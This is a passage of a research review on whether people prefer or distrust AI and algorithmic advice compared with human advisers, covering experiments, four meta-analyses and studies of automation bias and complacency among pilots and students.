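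Logg and colleagues also conclude that the professionals made less accurate forecasts because they ignored the algorithm. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. But the advice was poor on one of the three events. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and they came on 29 December. For the other two, it gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 (it did not) and a 54% chance that Britain would trigger its exit from the EU by July 2017 (it did).

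The experiment scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 1.55 on the sanctions and 0.42 on Britain, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.50. Following the advice could still have helped people whose own forecasts were worse. But three events, one of them decided in the last days of the year, are too few to show that professionals generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms.

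Professionals' response to AI advice may also depend on what the AI recommends. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, experts evaluated possible investments. AI advice to invest had no significant effect on their evaluations, because they believed that a sound decision to invest required tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into rules) and that AI could not use it effectively. The experts did not show this asymmetry with human advice. Averaging the effect of advice across all recommendations would hide such a pattern.

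### Experiments that found the reverse or no difference

In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people whether they would have an operation in imagined medical scenarios. People were more likely to follow a physician's recommendation than a computer program's, and they trusted the physician more to make a good one.

Responsibility may be part of the explanation. Participants felt less responsible for a decision when they followed a recommendation than when they went against it, and following a physician's recommendation reduced their sense of responsibility more than following a computer's did. This difference partly accounted for their greater willingness to follow the physician. In a second study, people wanted more control over the decision when the recommendation came from a computer. People could have both reactions even if they believed the computer was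 as accurate as the physician.

Logg and colleagues object that there is no agreed standard for how much weight a single expert's advice deserves. Without such a standard, nobody can say that Promberger and Baron's participants made a mistake.

The finding in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is harder to explain away. Two groups forecasting stock prices received identical advice, which one group believed came from a human expert and the other from a statistical forecasting method. The supposed expert had more influence. Logg and colleagues found the opposite, although they too measured how people responded to identical advice under different labels, so the choice of method cannot explain the disagreement.

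*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which participants judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some believed that the answers came from human economists, and others believed that they came from AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour either source. This task differs from taking advice because judging someone else's answer does not require giving up one's own. The null result also does not prove that people regard the two sources as equal, since any difference may have been too small or too inconsistent for the experiment to detect.

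### What changes the direction of the effect

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that earlier experiments that found aversion had usually described the human as a physician, an expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found appreciation had usually described the human as another participant or a group of participants. Hou and Jung then produced both results themselves by changing the descriptions.

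In the first experiment, the human adviser was another worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the machine was an "Artificial Intelligence System" with an impressive-sounding name. Both were described as having scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. Participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's advice 0.45. In the second experiment, the human advice came from a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine advice came from an algorithm that combined several Mechanical Turk workers' answers. Participants gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's advice 0.45.

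The advice was always 6 to 9 points above or below the participant's first answer on a scale from 0 to 100, so participants could not judge a source's quality by how far its advice was from their answer. They rated the AI's expertise higher in the first experiment and the experts' higher in the second, the same pattern as in the weight they gave the advice.

The art experts' advantage appeared on analytical questions, such as how many shapes in a picture were green triangles, but was not significant on questions about creativity, their supposed speciality. The difference between the two kinds of question was uncertain (p = .058 on the more cautious test), but it weakly suggests that people responded more to the prestige of the word "experts" than to relevant knowledge.

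A third experiment gave each participant one of three human sources and one of three machine sources:

| Source | Weight of advice |
| --- | --- |
| Group of experts | 0.69 |
| AI that outscored most participants | 0.61 |
| Computer picked at random | 0.56 |
| Algorithm combining workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Person picked at random | 0.44 |
| Worker who outscored most participants | 0.41 |

The weight people gave to advice varied by up to 0.28 among the human sources but by only 0.10 among the machine sources. Averaged over all three labels, it was 0.52 for humans and 0.56 for machines, not a significant difference. A researcher would have reported aversion after comparing only the experts with the algorithm, or appreciation after comparing only the AI with the worker.

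Hou and Jung excluded most of the participants in these experiments, which is a serious weakness. They kept 47 of 120 in the first, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They set the exclusion rules in advance, but one rule removed anyone whose answer moved far away from the advice or far beyond it, so exclusion depended partly on the behaviour under study. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences in the third experiment were between the experts and the two other human sources. The reversal between the first two experiments is better evidence, because each of their participants saw both kinds of source.

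Expertise does not explain every result. In Logg and colleagues' fourth experiment, online participants gave more weight to the algorithm overall, even though the human advice for three of the four questions was the average forecast from a forecasting tournament. Hou and Jung list the human in this experiment as a randomly chosen participant, but that was the case only in the follow-up. Antoniou's participants did not favour human economists over chatbots. The meta-analyses in the next section test the pattern on far more experiments.

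Information about accuracy can outweigh the expert label. Hou and Jung describe experiments by Bigman and Gray in which people mostly preferred humans to machines for moral decisions. The preference reversed when a doctor had a 75% success rate and a computer system had a 95% success rate. When researchers don't state accuracy, participants have to guess it, and a title such as "doctor" is one of their few clues.

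Asking people to choose an adviser seems to give results in the same direction as measuring how they use advice they receive. In Logg and colleagues' second experiment, another 52 participants chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm. The method may matter more once people get feedback. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025), point out that feedback has had opposite effects in studies that asked people to choose between sources and studies that measured how they used advice. However, the two groups of studies also used different forecasting tasks.

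How participants were paid does not predict the direction of the result either. Hou and Jung paid everyone a flat fee and found both aversion and appreciation. Logg and colleagues offered bonuses or raffle entries for accuracy and found appreciation. Antoniou describes an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which participants with money at stake showed no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as financial intermediary, and focused mainly on investment returns. Because these studies used different tasks, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of payment, and the bonuses were mostly small.

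Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found in two studies that people's stated preference for one source did not predict whether or how they used its advice. An organisation that surveys its staff about their attitudes to AI may therefore learn little about how much they will rely on it.

People's reaction to a piece of work can also differ from their reaction to a label saying who produced it. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) reports that surveyed adults mildly preferred AI-written messages to human-written ones, but were more satisfied when a message was labeled as human-written.

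### The dispute over medical AI

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) reported that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They proposed that this was due to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that an AI will overlook what is particular about one's own case.

Longoni and colleagues varied providers' accuracy in three of their experiments, 3A to 3C. Participants compared two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. The first provider was always human. The second was a human or an AI, and was as accurate as the first, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. The researchers concluded that participants resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better.

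Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, read the same data differently. They looked at participants who chose between a human and a more accurate AI, and calculated a 95% lower confidence limit for each average:

| Medical service | AI slightly better: average (lower limit) | AI much better: average (lower limit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
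| Emergency triage | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

All six averages and their lower limits are above 4, although the first lower limit is only just above it and the calculation assumes groups of equal size. People preferred the AI whenever it was more accurate. Accuracy also had two to three times as large an effect as whether the second provider was human or AI, by the measure Pezzo and Beckstead cite.

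In their 2020 reply, Longoni and colleagues said their claim was that being an AI counts against a provider but that better performance or a lower price can make up for it, not that people always prefer a human. They accepted that a few sentences in their paper could give that impression. In their 2020 rejoinder, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification. They added that, to their knowledge, none of the more than 25 articles that had cited the original paper mentioned that accuracy could overcome the resistance, and that two had cited it for the opposite claim.

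Pezzo and Beckstead are right that people, on average, preferred the AI when it was more accurate. "Resistance" is a misleading word for this behaviour, and the citations show that readers took it literally. Longoni and colleagues are right that people penalised the AI, which Pezzo and Beckstead do not dispute. When the AI and the human were equally accurate, people were indifferent or preferred the human. When the AI was more accurate, they preferred it less strongly than they preferred a human with the same advantage.

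Longoni and colleagues' claim that people were "less sensitive" to an AI's performance has weaker support. Lower sensitivity would mean that the same gain in accuracy raised preference less for an AI than for a human. But Pezzo and Beckstead note that the original analysis found no significant interaction between accuracy and type of provider. The data fit a simpler description, in which people prefer a human to an equally accurate AI, but better accuracy raises preference for either by about the same amount.

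The two sides also disagree about Study 4, in which participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Longoni and colleagues say it shows "unambiguously" that a large enough advantage in performance could lead people to prefer an AI. Yet they also report that the type of provider mattered most in that study, with accuracy a close second. If they calculated importance in the usual way, from the gap between an attribute's best and worst levels, then the largest accuracy advantage in the study did not quite offset participants' preference for a human. Pezzo and Beckstead are therefore right that Study 4 does not demonstrate the claim, and Experiments 3A to 3C remain the better evidence for it.

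People's resistance to medical AI also depends on how the AI is used. Longoni and colleagues found that it disappeared when the AI offered care described as personalized, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a later study of US adults with compatible results. People were more likely to choose medical AI in scenarios where it performed better and in those where a clinician was present.

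## What the large meta-analyses of preference find

Across hundreds of experiments, people respond on average slightly less favourably to an AI than to a human in the same role. The average is a poor guide to any particular setting, because results vary so widely that about a third of settings would favour the AI.

Four recent meta-analyses compare the two kinds of response. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why some experiments find aversion and others appreciation. The other two come from marketing. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, looked at which features of an AI make people accept it. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, compared customers' responses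 to robots, chatbots and algorithms.

| Meta-analysis | Effects | Participants | Average d (negative values favour the human) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |
| Gelbrich and colleagues | 943 | 281,954 | −0.26 |
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 in some contexts, −0.50 in the rest |

Gelbrich and colleagues reported a correlation of −.127, which a standard conversion turns into −0.26. They also corrected for measurement error, which makes their figure somewhat larger. An average of −0.21 means that a randomly chosen person responding to an AI will be more favourable than a randomly chosen person responding to a human about 44% of the time.

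The four meta-analyses draw on much the same literature, so their results are not independent. Qin and colleagues' list of articles, for example, includes the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Longoni, Promberger, Hou and their co-authors.

### From the spread to a share of settings

The 95% confidence interval for Zehnle and colleagues' average runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so the average is clearly below zero. The prediction interval runs from −1.20, a very strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the AI.

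The same figures imply that 34% of settings favour the AI, assuming the true effects follow a bell-shaped distribution. The variance of those effects is 0.110 between articles plus 0.140 between effects within an article, about 0.25 in total, which gives a standard deviation of 0.50. Zero, above which effects favour the AI, is therefore 0.21 ÷ 0.50 = 0.42 standard deviations above the average.

By the same method, about half of the true effects favour the human by at least 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. About a fifth favour the AI by at least 0.2, and the rest are closer to zero.

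A "setting" here is one comparison in one experiment, including the question participants answered. More than half of the variance is between effects from the same article, and those effects may concern different tasks or just different questions about one AI. Article averages vary less, and only about 26% of them would favour the AI. Both shares describe the situations researchers chose to study, not a random sample of workplaces.

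Li and colleagues found a similar spread. The middle half of their effects ran from −0.43 to 0.26, although sampling error accounts for a small part of that range.

### Capability and personalization

Qin and colleagues propose that people comparing an AI with a human consider whether the AI is more capable at the task and whether the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. In their framework, people prefer the AI only if it seems more capable and personalization seems unnecessary.

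MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task that meets both conditions. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples that meet only one. AI can match people at diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, but people want personal treatment for these tasks. Running an experiment with human participants may need little personalization, but AI has not yet proved competent at it.

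To test the framework, coders rated the 93 decision contexts in the original experiments on both dimensions, and the researchers split the contexts into four groups. The table gives the results from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* with eight outliers removed. The last column shows the result of the calculation above for each group.

| How coders rated the context | Effects | Average d | 80% prediction interval | Share of true effects favouring AI |
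| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI more capable, personalization unnecessary | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 | 81% |
| AI more capable, personalization necessary | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 | 1% |
| AI less capable, personalization necessary | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 | 18% |
| AI less capable, personalization unnecessary | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 | 17% |

On these figures, someone who knew only a context's group could guess the direction of the effect correctly at least four times in five. That would be useful to a designer, but it does not show that the framework can predict the result of a new experiment, because Qin and colleagues devised it to reconcile existing findings and then tested it on those findings.

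The coders' ratings are also close to what many of the experiments measured. For example, asking whether people see an AI as more capable than a human at forecasting share prices is nearly the same as asking whether they trust its forecasts more. This similarity alone would produce some agreement between the ratings and the results.

The framework did pass one test, which showed that not every plausible pair of dimensions would have worked. Thirteen coders rated the same contexts on how much they involved logical reasoning and how much they involved emotions. When the researchers replaced one or both of the original dimensions with these ratings, no group showed a significant preference for AI.

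The same test suggests that preference depends mostly on how capable AI seems. When emotion replaced personalization in the test, the averages were 0.07 and 0.18 where AI seemed more capable, and −0.50 and −0.53 where it seemed less capable. Personalization made a large difference only where AI seemed more capable, and the evidence for that comes mainly from the second row of the table, which has 27 effects from 14 samples. When the researchers moved the cutoffs to the median ratings, that group grew to 56 effects, and the share favouring AI rose from 1% to about 18%.

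For the framework to make a real prediction, coders would have to rate contexts that nobody has studied yet, and researchers would have to run the experiments afterwards. The ratings would also have to come from the right people, because one context can belong in two groups. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see the screening of job applications as impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal. For now, the framework describes past results well and gives a reasonable first guess about new ones.

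### Do people avoid algorithms for subjective tasks?

An older explanation is that people distrust algorithms more for subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition, than for objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) supported this with four online experiments on over 1,400 people and two field experiments on over 56,000.

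In one field experiment, Facebook users saw an ad for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the researchers' own summary, reports that 2.1% clicked on the human's ad for dating advice and 0.5% on the algorithm's, compared with 1.8% and 1.6% for financial advice. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes the other field experiment, in which the algorithm's dating ad attracted more clicks when it said that objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner.

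Dating and financial advice differ in many ways besides subjectivity, such as how embarrassing and personal they are. A click may also show curiosity more than trust. A third experiment avoided the differences between tasks by using only one. Participants forecast a stock index after reading that prices depend on either numerical indicators (the objective description) or feelings and intuition (the subjective one). Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) when participants had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

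This is good evidence that the description of a task changes how much people rely on an algorithm. But the scores are for the algorithm only, so they don't show whether people would have relied more on a human.

The pooled evidence that people are generally more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks is weak. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.26 for subjective tasks (69 effects) and −0.19 for objective ones (350 effects), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .37). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.23 more aversion in subjective tasks to 0.09 less, which rules out a large general difference but not a modest one. In Qin and colleagues' supplement, contexts that involved little logical reasoning did not consistently produce more aversion either.

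Gelbrich and colleagues give some support to a related idea, at least for algorithms. They distinguished utilitarian contexts, where customers want something useful, from hedonic contexts, where they want pleasure. Customers responded much better to algorithms in utilitarian contexts, by roughly 0.7 in d with other features held constant. The context made no significant difference for chatbots or robots. If subjectivity also matters only for some kinds of AI, pooling them would hide its effect.

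Describing machines as capable of human skills does not always help either. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports experiments in which participants read about machines' cognitive or emotional abilities before reading computer-written stories. They still rated the writing lower when they learned that a computer had written it. Giving the program a name and a gender did not reliably help.

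### Experts, capability and conflicting moderators

Who the human is matters more clearly than how subjective the task is. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.27 when AI was compared with an expert and 0.01 when it was compared with a non-expert, a significant difference (p = .012). This fits the pattern that Hou and Jung produced by changing how the advisers were described.

The overall average also depends on how often AI was compared with an expert, which was the case for 81% of the effects. Had half of them used a non-expert, the average would have been about −0.13. The contrast between experts and non-experts may partly reflect other differences between the experiments, since those with experts may more often involve medicine or law. The average of 0.01 for comparisons with non-experts is too small to count as algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues found differences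 of around 0.4, well above what is typical of such comparisons.

Preference also depends on how well the AI performs. Zehnle and colleagues' average was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when it was equally good and −0.11 when it was better, though the last figure was not significantly different from zero. Li and colleagues found that people accepted an AI more when they saw it as more capable than humans, by 0.48 after adjustment for other features, but only 21 of their effects fell in that category. Together with Qin and colleagues' results, these findings make capability the most consistent moderator across the meta-analyses. They also fit Pezzo and Beckstead's point that better accuracy can make up for a preference for humans.

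In Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, 62.5% of the effects have no information on how well the AI performed relative to the human. In another 6%, the AI was worse. Only 31% come from comparisons where the AI was at least as good, as the definition of algorithm aversion requires. The average effect when the two performed equally well is close to the overall average, which suggests that the missing information has not badly distorted the result.

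Healthcare is not unusual in these data, with an average of −0.19 compared with −0.12 for operations and management. Aversion was significantly stronger in social welfare (−0.40) and in law and public safety (−0.45). Li and colleagues likewise found lower acceptance for tasks that involved moral judgment or sensitive personal data, by about 0.2 in each case.

On several other moderators, the meta-analyses disagree:

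| Feature of the experiment | Zehnle and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Gelbrich and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot instead of algorithm | More aversion | More appreciation | Not tested | More aversion |
| Each participant judges both AI and human | More aversion | Less appreciation | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Extra pay for good performance | No clear difference | Not tested | More acceptance | Not tested |
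| AI made to seem human | No clear difference | Not tested | Less acceptance | Better for robots, worse for chatbots |

The meta-analyses may disagree less about robots than they seem to. Zehnle and colleagues' estimate of −0.83 for robots is based on only 13 effects. Gelbrich and colleagues had 264 and found a much smaller disadvantage, about −0.34 for robots compared with −0.21 for algorithms. Customers saw robots as less warm and less human than the other kinds of AI, but not significantly less competent. Qin and colleagues' finding concerns the strength of appreciation, so it may apply mainly where people already see the machine as more capable and don't want personal treatment.

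The disagreement over pay is harder to resolve. Li and colleagues found that incentives raised acceptance by 0.36. Zehnle and colleagues found no significant difference between the averages with real incentives (−0.16) and without them (−0.22, p = .54). Li and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments, but adjusted estimates can depend heavily on which features are included. The best test would randomly assign people to be paid or not within a single experiment, and neither result comes from such a test.

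### Attitudes and behaviour

Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers rated automated agents as less warm and less competent than human ones, but that their behaviour hardly differed. The correlations were −.021 for behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it, and −.014 for behaviour towards the firm, such as buying. Neither differed significantly from zero.

Gelbrich and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that customers choose and buy from automated agents as if they were dealing with people. Their two estimates come from 51 and 24 effects, and both 95% intervals extend to about −.12, slightly beyond their equivalence limit of −.1 and close to the overall average of −.127. The results are compatible with no aversion in behaviour, but also with nearly the average amount.

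Part of the gap also comes from what they counted as a response to the AI. Their 943 effects include 60 ratings of how human the agent seemed, with an average correlation of −.380. Rating a robot as less human than a person is accurate and doesn't imply dislike. Removing these ratings would bring the overall average only slightly closer to zero, because there are so few.

Li and colleagues appear to contradict the finding on behaviour. Their average effects were −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, with no significant difference. After they adjusted for other features, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes. However, their definition of behaviour includes intentions, which Gelbrich and colleagues counted separately and found to be clearly negative. An intention to use an AI in an imagined situation may be closer to an attitude than to an action. Also, only seven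 of Li and colleagues' 287 effects came from real-world settings.

Zehnle and colleagues' estimates fall in between. The average was −0.14 for measured behaviour and −0.23 for other responses, but the difference was not significant (p = .29). Among those other responses, feelings about AI (−0.31) were significantly more negative than judgments about matters such as its competence (−0.11). Qin and colleagues found that appreciation, where it occurred, was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Both appreciation and aversion may therefore be weaker in behaviour than in attitudes, but the evidence is too limited to be confident.

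### Has aversion declined?

Experiments published since 2020 show much less aversion than earlier ones. These are Zehnle and colleagues' averages by period:

| Published | All responses | Judgments | Feelings | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
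| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The first row is unreliable because it rests on only 14 effects. The fall in aversion between the last two periods is better supported, but Zehnle and colleagues' description of it as "approaching a null-effect" fits judgments better than the other responses. Feelings and behaviour were still significantly negative in the last period, as was the overall average.

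The trend could reflect changes in what researchers study rather than in what people think. Later experiments may have used better AI systems, different tasks or less expert humans. Early experiments on a striking effect also tend to overstate it. Li and colleagues provide some evidence against the first explanation, because acceptance still rose by 0.02 per year after they adjusted for features of the AI, task, participants and method. At that rate, an aversion of 0.15 would disappear in seven or eight years, but the trend may not stay linear.

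Gelbrich and colleagues found improvement over time for chatbots and algorithms but not for robots. They had to test the trends for chatbots and algorithms without controlling for the experiments' methods and participants, because these were too closely related to publication year. They also used publication year instead of the year researchers collected the data, which can be considerably earlier.

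All of this evidence is old for such a fast-changing subject. Zehnle and colleagues' data end in 2023, Gelbrich and colleagues' in June of that year, and the newest articles on Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so very few participants can have used such a chatbot regularly. The averages mostly describe people's reactions to AI they had only read about.

### The experiments behind the averages

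Most of the experiments asked people to imagine a situation. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, 90% of the effects came from text-only materials. About 12% came from experiments with real incentives, 15% from measured behaviour and 5% from field settings. Gelbrich and colleagues drew on more realistic evidence. About 30% of their studies involved real interactions, and two-thirds of those took place in the field.

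Zehnle and colleagues report that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, and suggest that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it, but their individual comparisons give this little support. Aversion was somewhat smaller when studies used real incentives or measured behaviour, but slightly larger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and when the materials were richer than text (−0.26 against −0.20). None of these differences was significant. With only 21 effects from the field, the field comparison could have detected only a large difference.

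The selection of articles may also have introduced error. Li and colleagues used only published work from journals and conferences in the top half of their fields, whereas Gelbrich and colleagues also searched for dissertations, preprints and other unpublished studies. Qin and colleagues' tests for publication bias gave mixed results.

The averages also mostly concern AI that takes over a human's role. Gelbrich and colleagues excluded experiments in which the AI supported a human employee, and 80% of Zehnle and colleagues' effects involved an AI with extensive autonomy. That is the situation of a customer or patient who deals with a machine instead of a person, whereas someone who oversees an AI receives its output and makes the final decision.

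People showed little aversion to AI in the conditions closest to the overseer's position. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.05 (95% interval about −0.17 to 0.07) when the AI had limited autonomy, compared with −0.28 when it had extensive autonomy. After adjustment, Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 higher for an AI that gave advice than for one that acted with little or no human intervention. The two meta-analyses used different coding schemes, but both found that people object less to an AI that leaves the decision to a human.

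## Do people watching an automated system miss its failures?

People watching an automated system miss failures they would have noticed without it, at least when they also have other work to do. The best evidence is an experiment on students that included a control group. The most quoted figure comes from airline pilots and depends on a difference of two crews.

### The engine-fire checklist

Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve two-pilot crews from one airline fly short trips in a NASA simulator. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic checklist that required a pilot to acknowledge every item, and four used an electronic checklist that marked completed items automatically.

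Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined how twelve crews handled an emergency on their last simulated flight. The aircraft hit birds just after take-off. A fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out, with no other sign of fire. Both engines lost power, and the right one was producing very little thrust, so shutting down the left one was a mistake. Five of the eight crews with an electronic checklist made this mistake, as did one of the four with a paper checklist. All the crews landed safely.

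Later papers usually quote this result as 75% against 25%. With only four crews per checklist, that means three of the four crews using one electronic version and one of the four using paper. If the checklist made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Comparing all eight electronic crews with the paper crews gives nearly the same probability.

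Mosier and colleagues wrote that more automatic checklists "may lead to dangerous operational errors" by discouraging crews from gathering information. The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. But an experienced pilot who watched every flight from a spare seat rated the crews with the automatic checklist highest for communication and decision-making, at an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the crews with paper checklists.

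Later accounts of the experiment are less cautious. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots followed a faulty recommendation to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and does not give the sample size. The figure actually refers to crews, who had to choose between two damaged engines after a brief warning. The experiment is a reasonable source for the idea of automation bias, but it can't show how common the bias is.

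### Pilots without a control group

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots, all used to computerised cockpits, fly a simulator alone. The automation failed in a few ways without alerting them, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. When a false engine-fire message appeared, they shut the engine down, although the engine's other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

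These pilots were professionals doing something close to their job, so the result is more worrying than one from students. But no group flew without the automation. Some pilots might have set the wrong altitude by hand or missed a radio change while busy, so the 55% is a rate of missed failures, not a measure of automation bias. Each pilot also faced only a handful of failures.

Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this study were more likely to make omission errors, which goes against the hope that expertise protects people. But this is a correlation among 25 people, and in a sample that small a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The results are better evidence that experienced people make these errors than that experience makes the errors more likely.

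### Students with a control group

Skitka's first experiment (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) supplied the missing comparison. Students with the monitoring aid missed more of the six events it failed to report than students without it. The standardized difference is about 1.5, which is very large. According to the paper's discussion, students with the aid got 65% of these events right, but the paper's own averages give 59%.

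Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) told the industry that the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. That is a strong conclusion to draw from undergraduates who took part for course credit and used a joystick and four gauges in a session of little more than an hour. The aid also raised the students' overall score. Still, the experiment clearly shows that an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise see.

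The students differed greatly in how often they followed wrong directives. Of the 39 whose responses to these directives Skitka analysed, one followed none of the six and nine followed all six, so the average of 3.92 describes few of them well.

Some of that variation was correlated with what the students believed about the aid. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it failed more often made fewer. In the text, Skitka reports the reverse of this last result, saying that the students who trusted the aid's reliability most made the fewest errors. Skitka seems to have read estimates of how often the aid failed as estimates of how reliable it was.

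A second experiment tested whether working in pairs helps. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work together, all with the aid. Across both arrangements, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid did not report and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. The pairs did not do significantly better on either measure. But each co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and the scores varied so much that a second person could have prevented about a third of the missed events without the difference reaching significance. The result rules out a second person as a complete solution, but a second person may still help.

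### Steady automation and competing work

The experiments described so far compared people with and without an aid. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) instead varied how the automation behaved over time. Its 24 participants, none of them pilots, steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while a program monitored the engine readings and corrected malfunctions. When the program missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

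For some participants, the program caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%, through four half-hour sessions. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected 82% of the program's failures when its reliability kept changing but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

People whose program was consistently poor also missed many of its failures, even though it let through nearly half of all malfunctions, so high reliability can't fully explain the misses. People seem to stop checking a program if its performance is merely consistent, perhaps because nothing prompts them to reconsider how well it is doing.

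In a further experiment, 16 people whose only task was to watch the engine readings caught nearly all of the failures, whether or not the program's reliability changed. So people could see the failures but missed them when they also had to steer.

The main comparison in this design was between groups that all had automation. It shows that one kind of automation leads to worse monitoring than another, but not whether people would have done better without automation, which is the question for automation bias.

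The screen layout could have been part of the explanation, since the engine readings were off to one side. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved them to the centre and found the same pattern. The replication is useful, but it came from the same research group and had six people in each condition.

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

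Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to researchers' conclusion that people who missed failures were complacent. Someone watching several displays can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure appears. Complacency means checking less often than the system's reliability warrants, so a researcher has to know how often a person should check before calling that person complacent.

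Suppose that looking at a gauge takes five seconds, and that missing a failure wastes ten minutes of work. Looking saves time on average only if the chance of finding a failure is above 5 in 600, or 1 in 120. If only one look in 1,000 would find a failure, the best policy is never to look, and a person who follows it will miss every failure without being complacent. If a missed failure means a crash, the same person should look constantly, and a single miss may then be due to neglect or just bad luck.

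In the 1993 experiment, nobody worked out how often participants should have checked the automated system. Participants had to divide their time between steering, fuel and engines, with no stated penalty for failing at any of them. Those whose automation had constant reliability may have put more effort into steering because it seemed to matter more.

The objection does not apply to automation bias when researchers define it by its result. Skitka's students missed events with the aid that other students caught without it, even if ignoring the gauges was a sensible use of their time. But the objection does affect how an employer should respond to such errors, because if operators already check at the best rate, demanding more vigilance will only move the errors to another part of the job.

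Researchers responded to Moray by directly measuring how much people checked. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the 1993 design with an eye tracker and found that people looked at the automated readings less often when the program's reliability was constant. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft after their automated aid failed had looked at the radar less than they did without the aid. These results show that people check less, but not whether they check too little.

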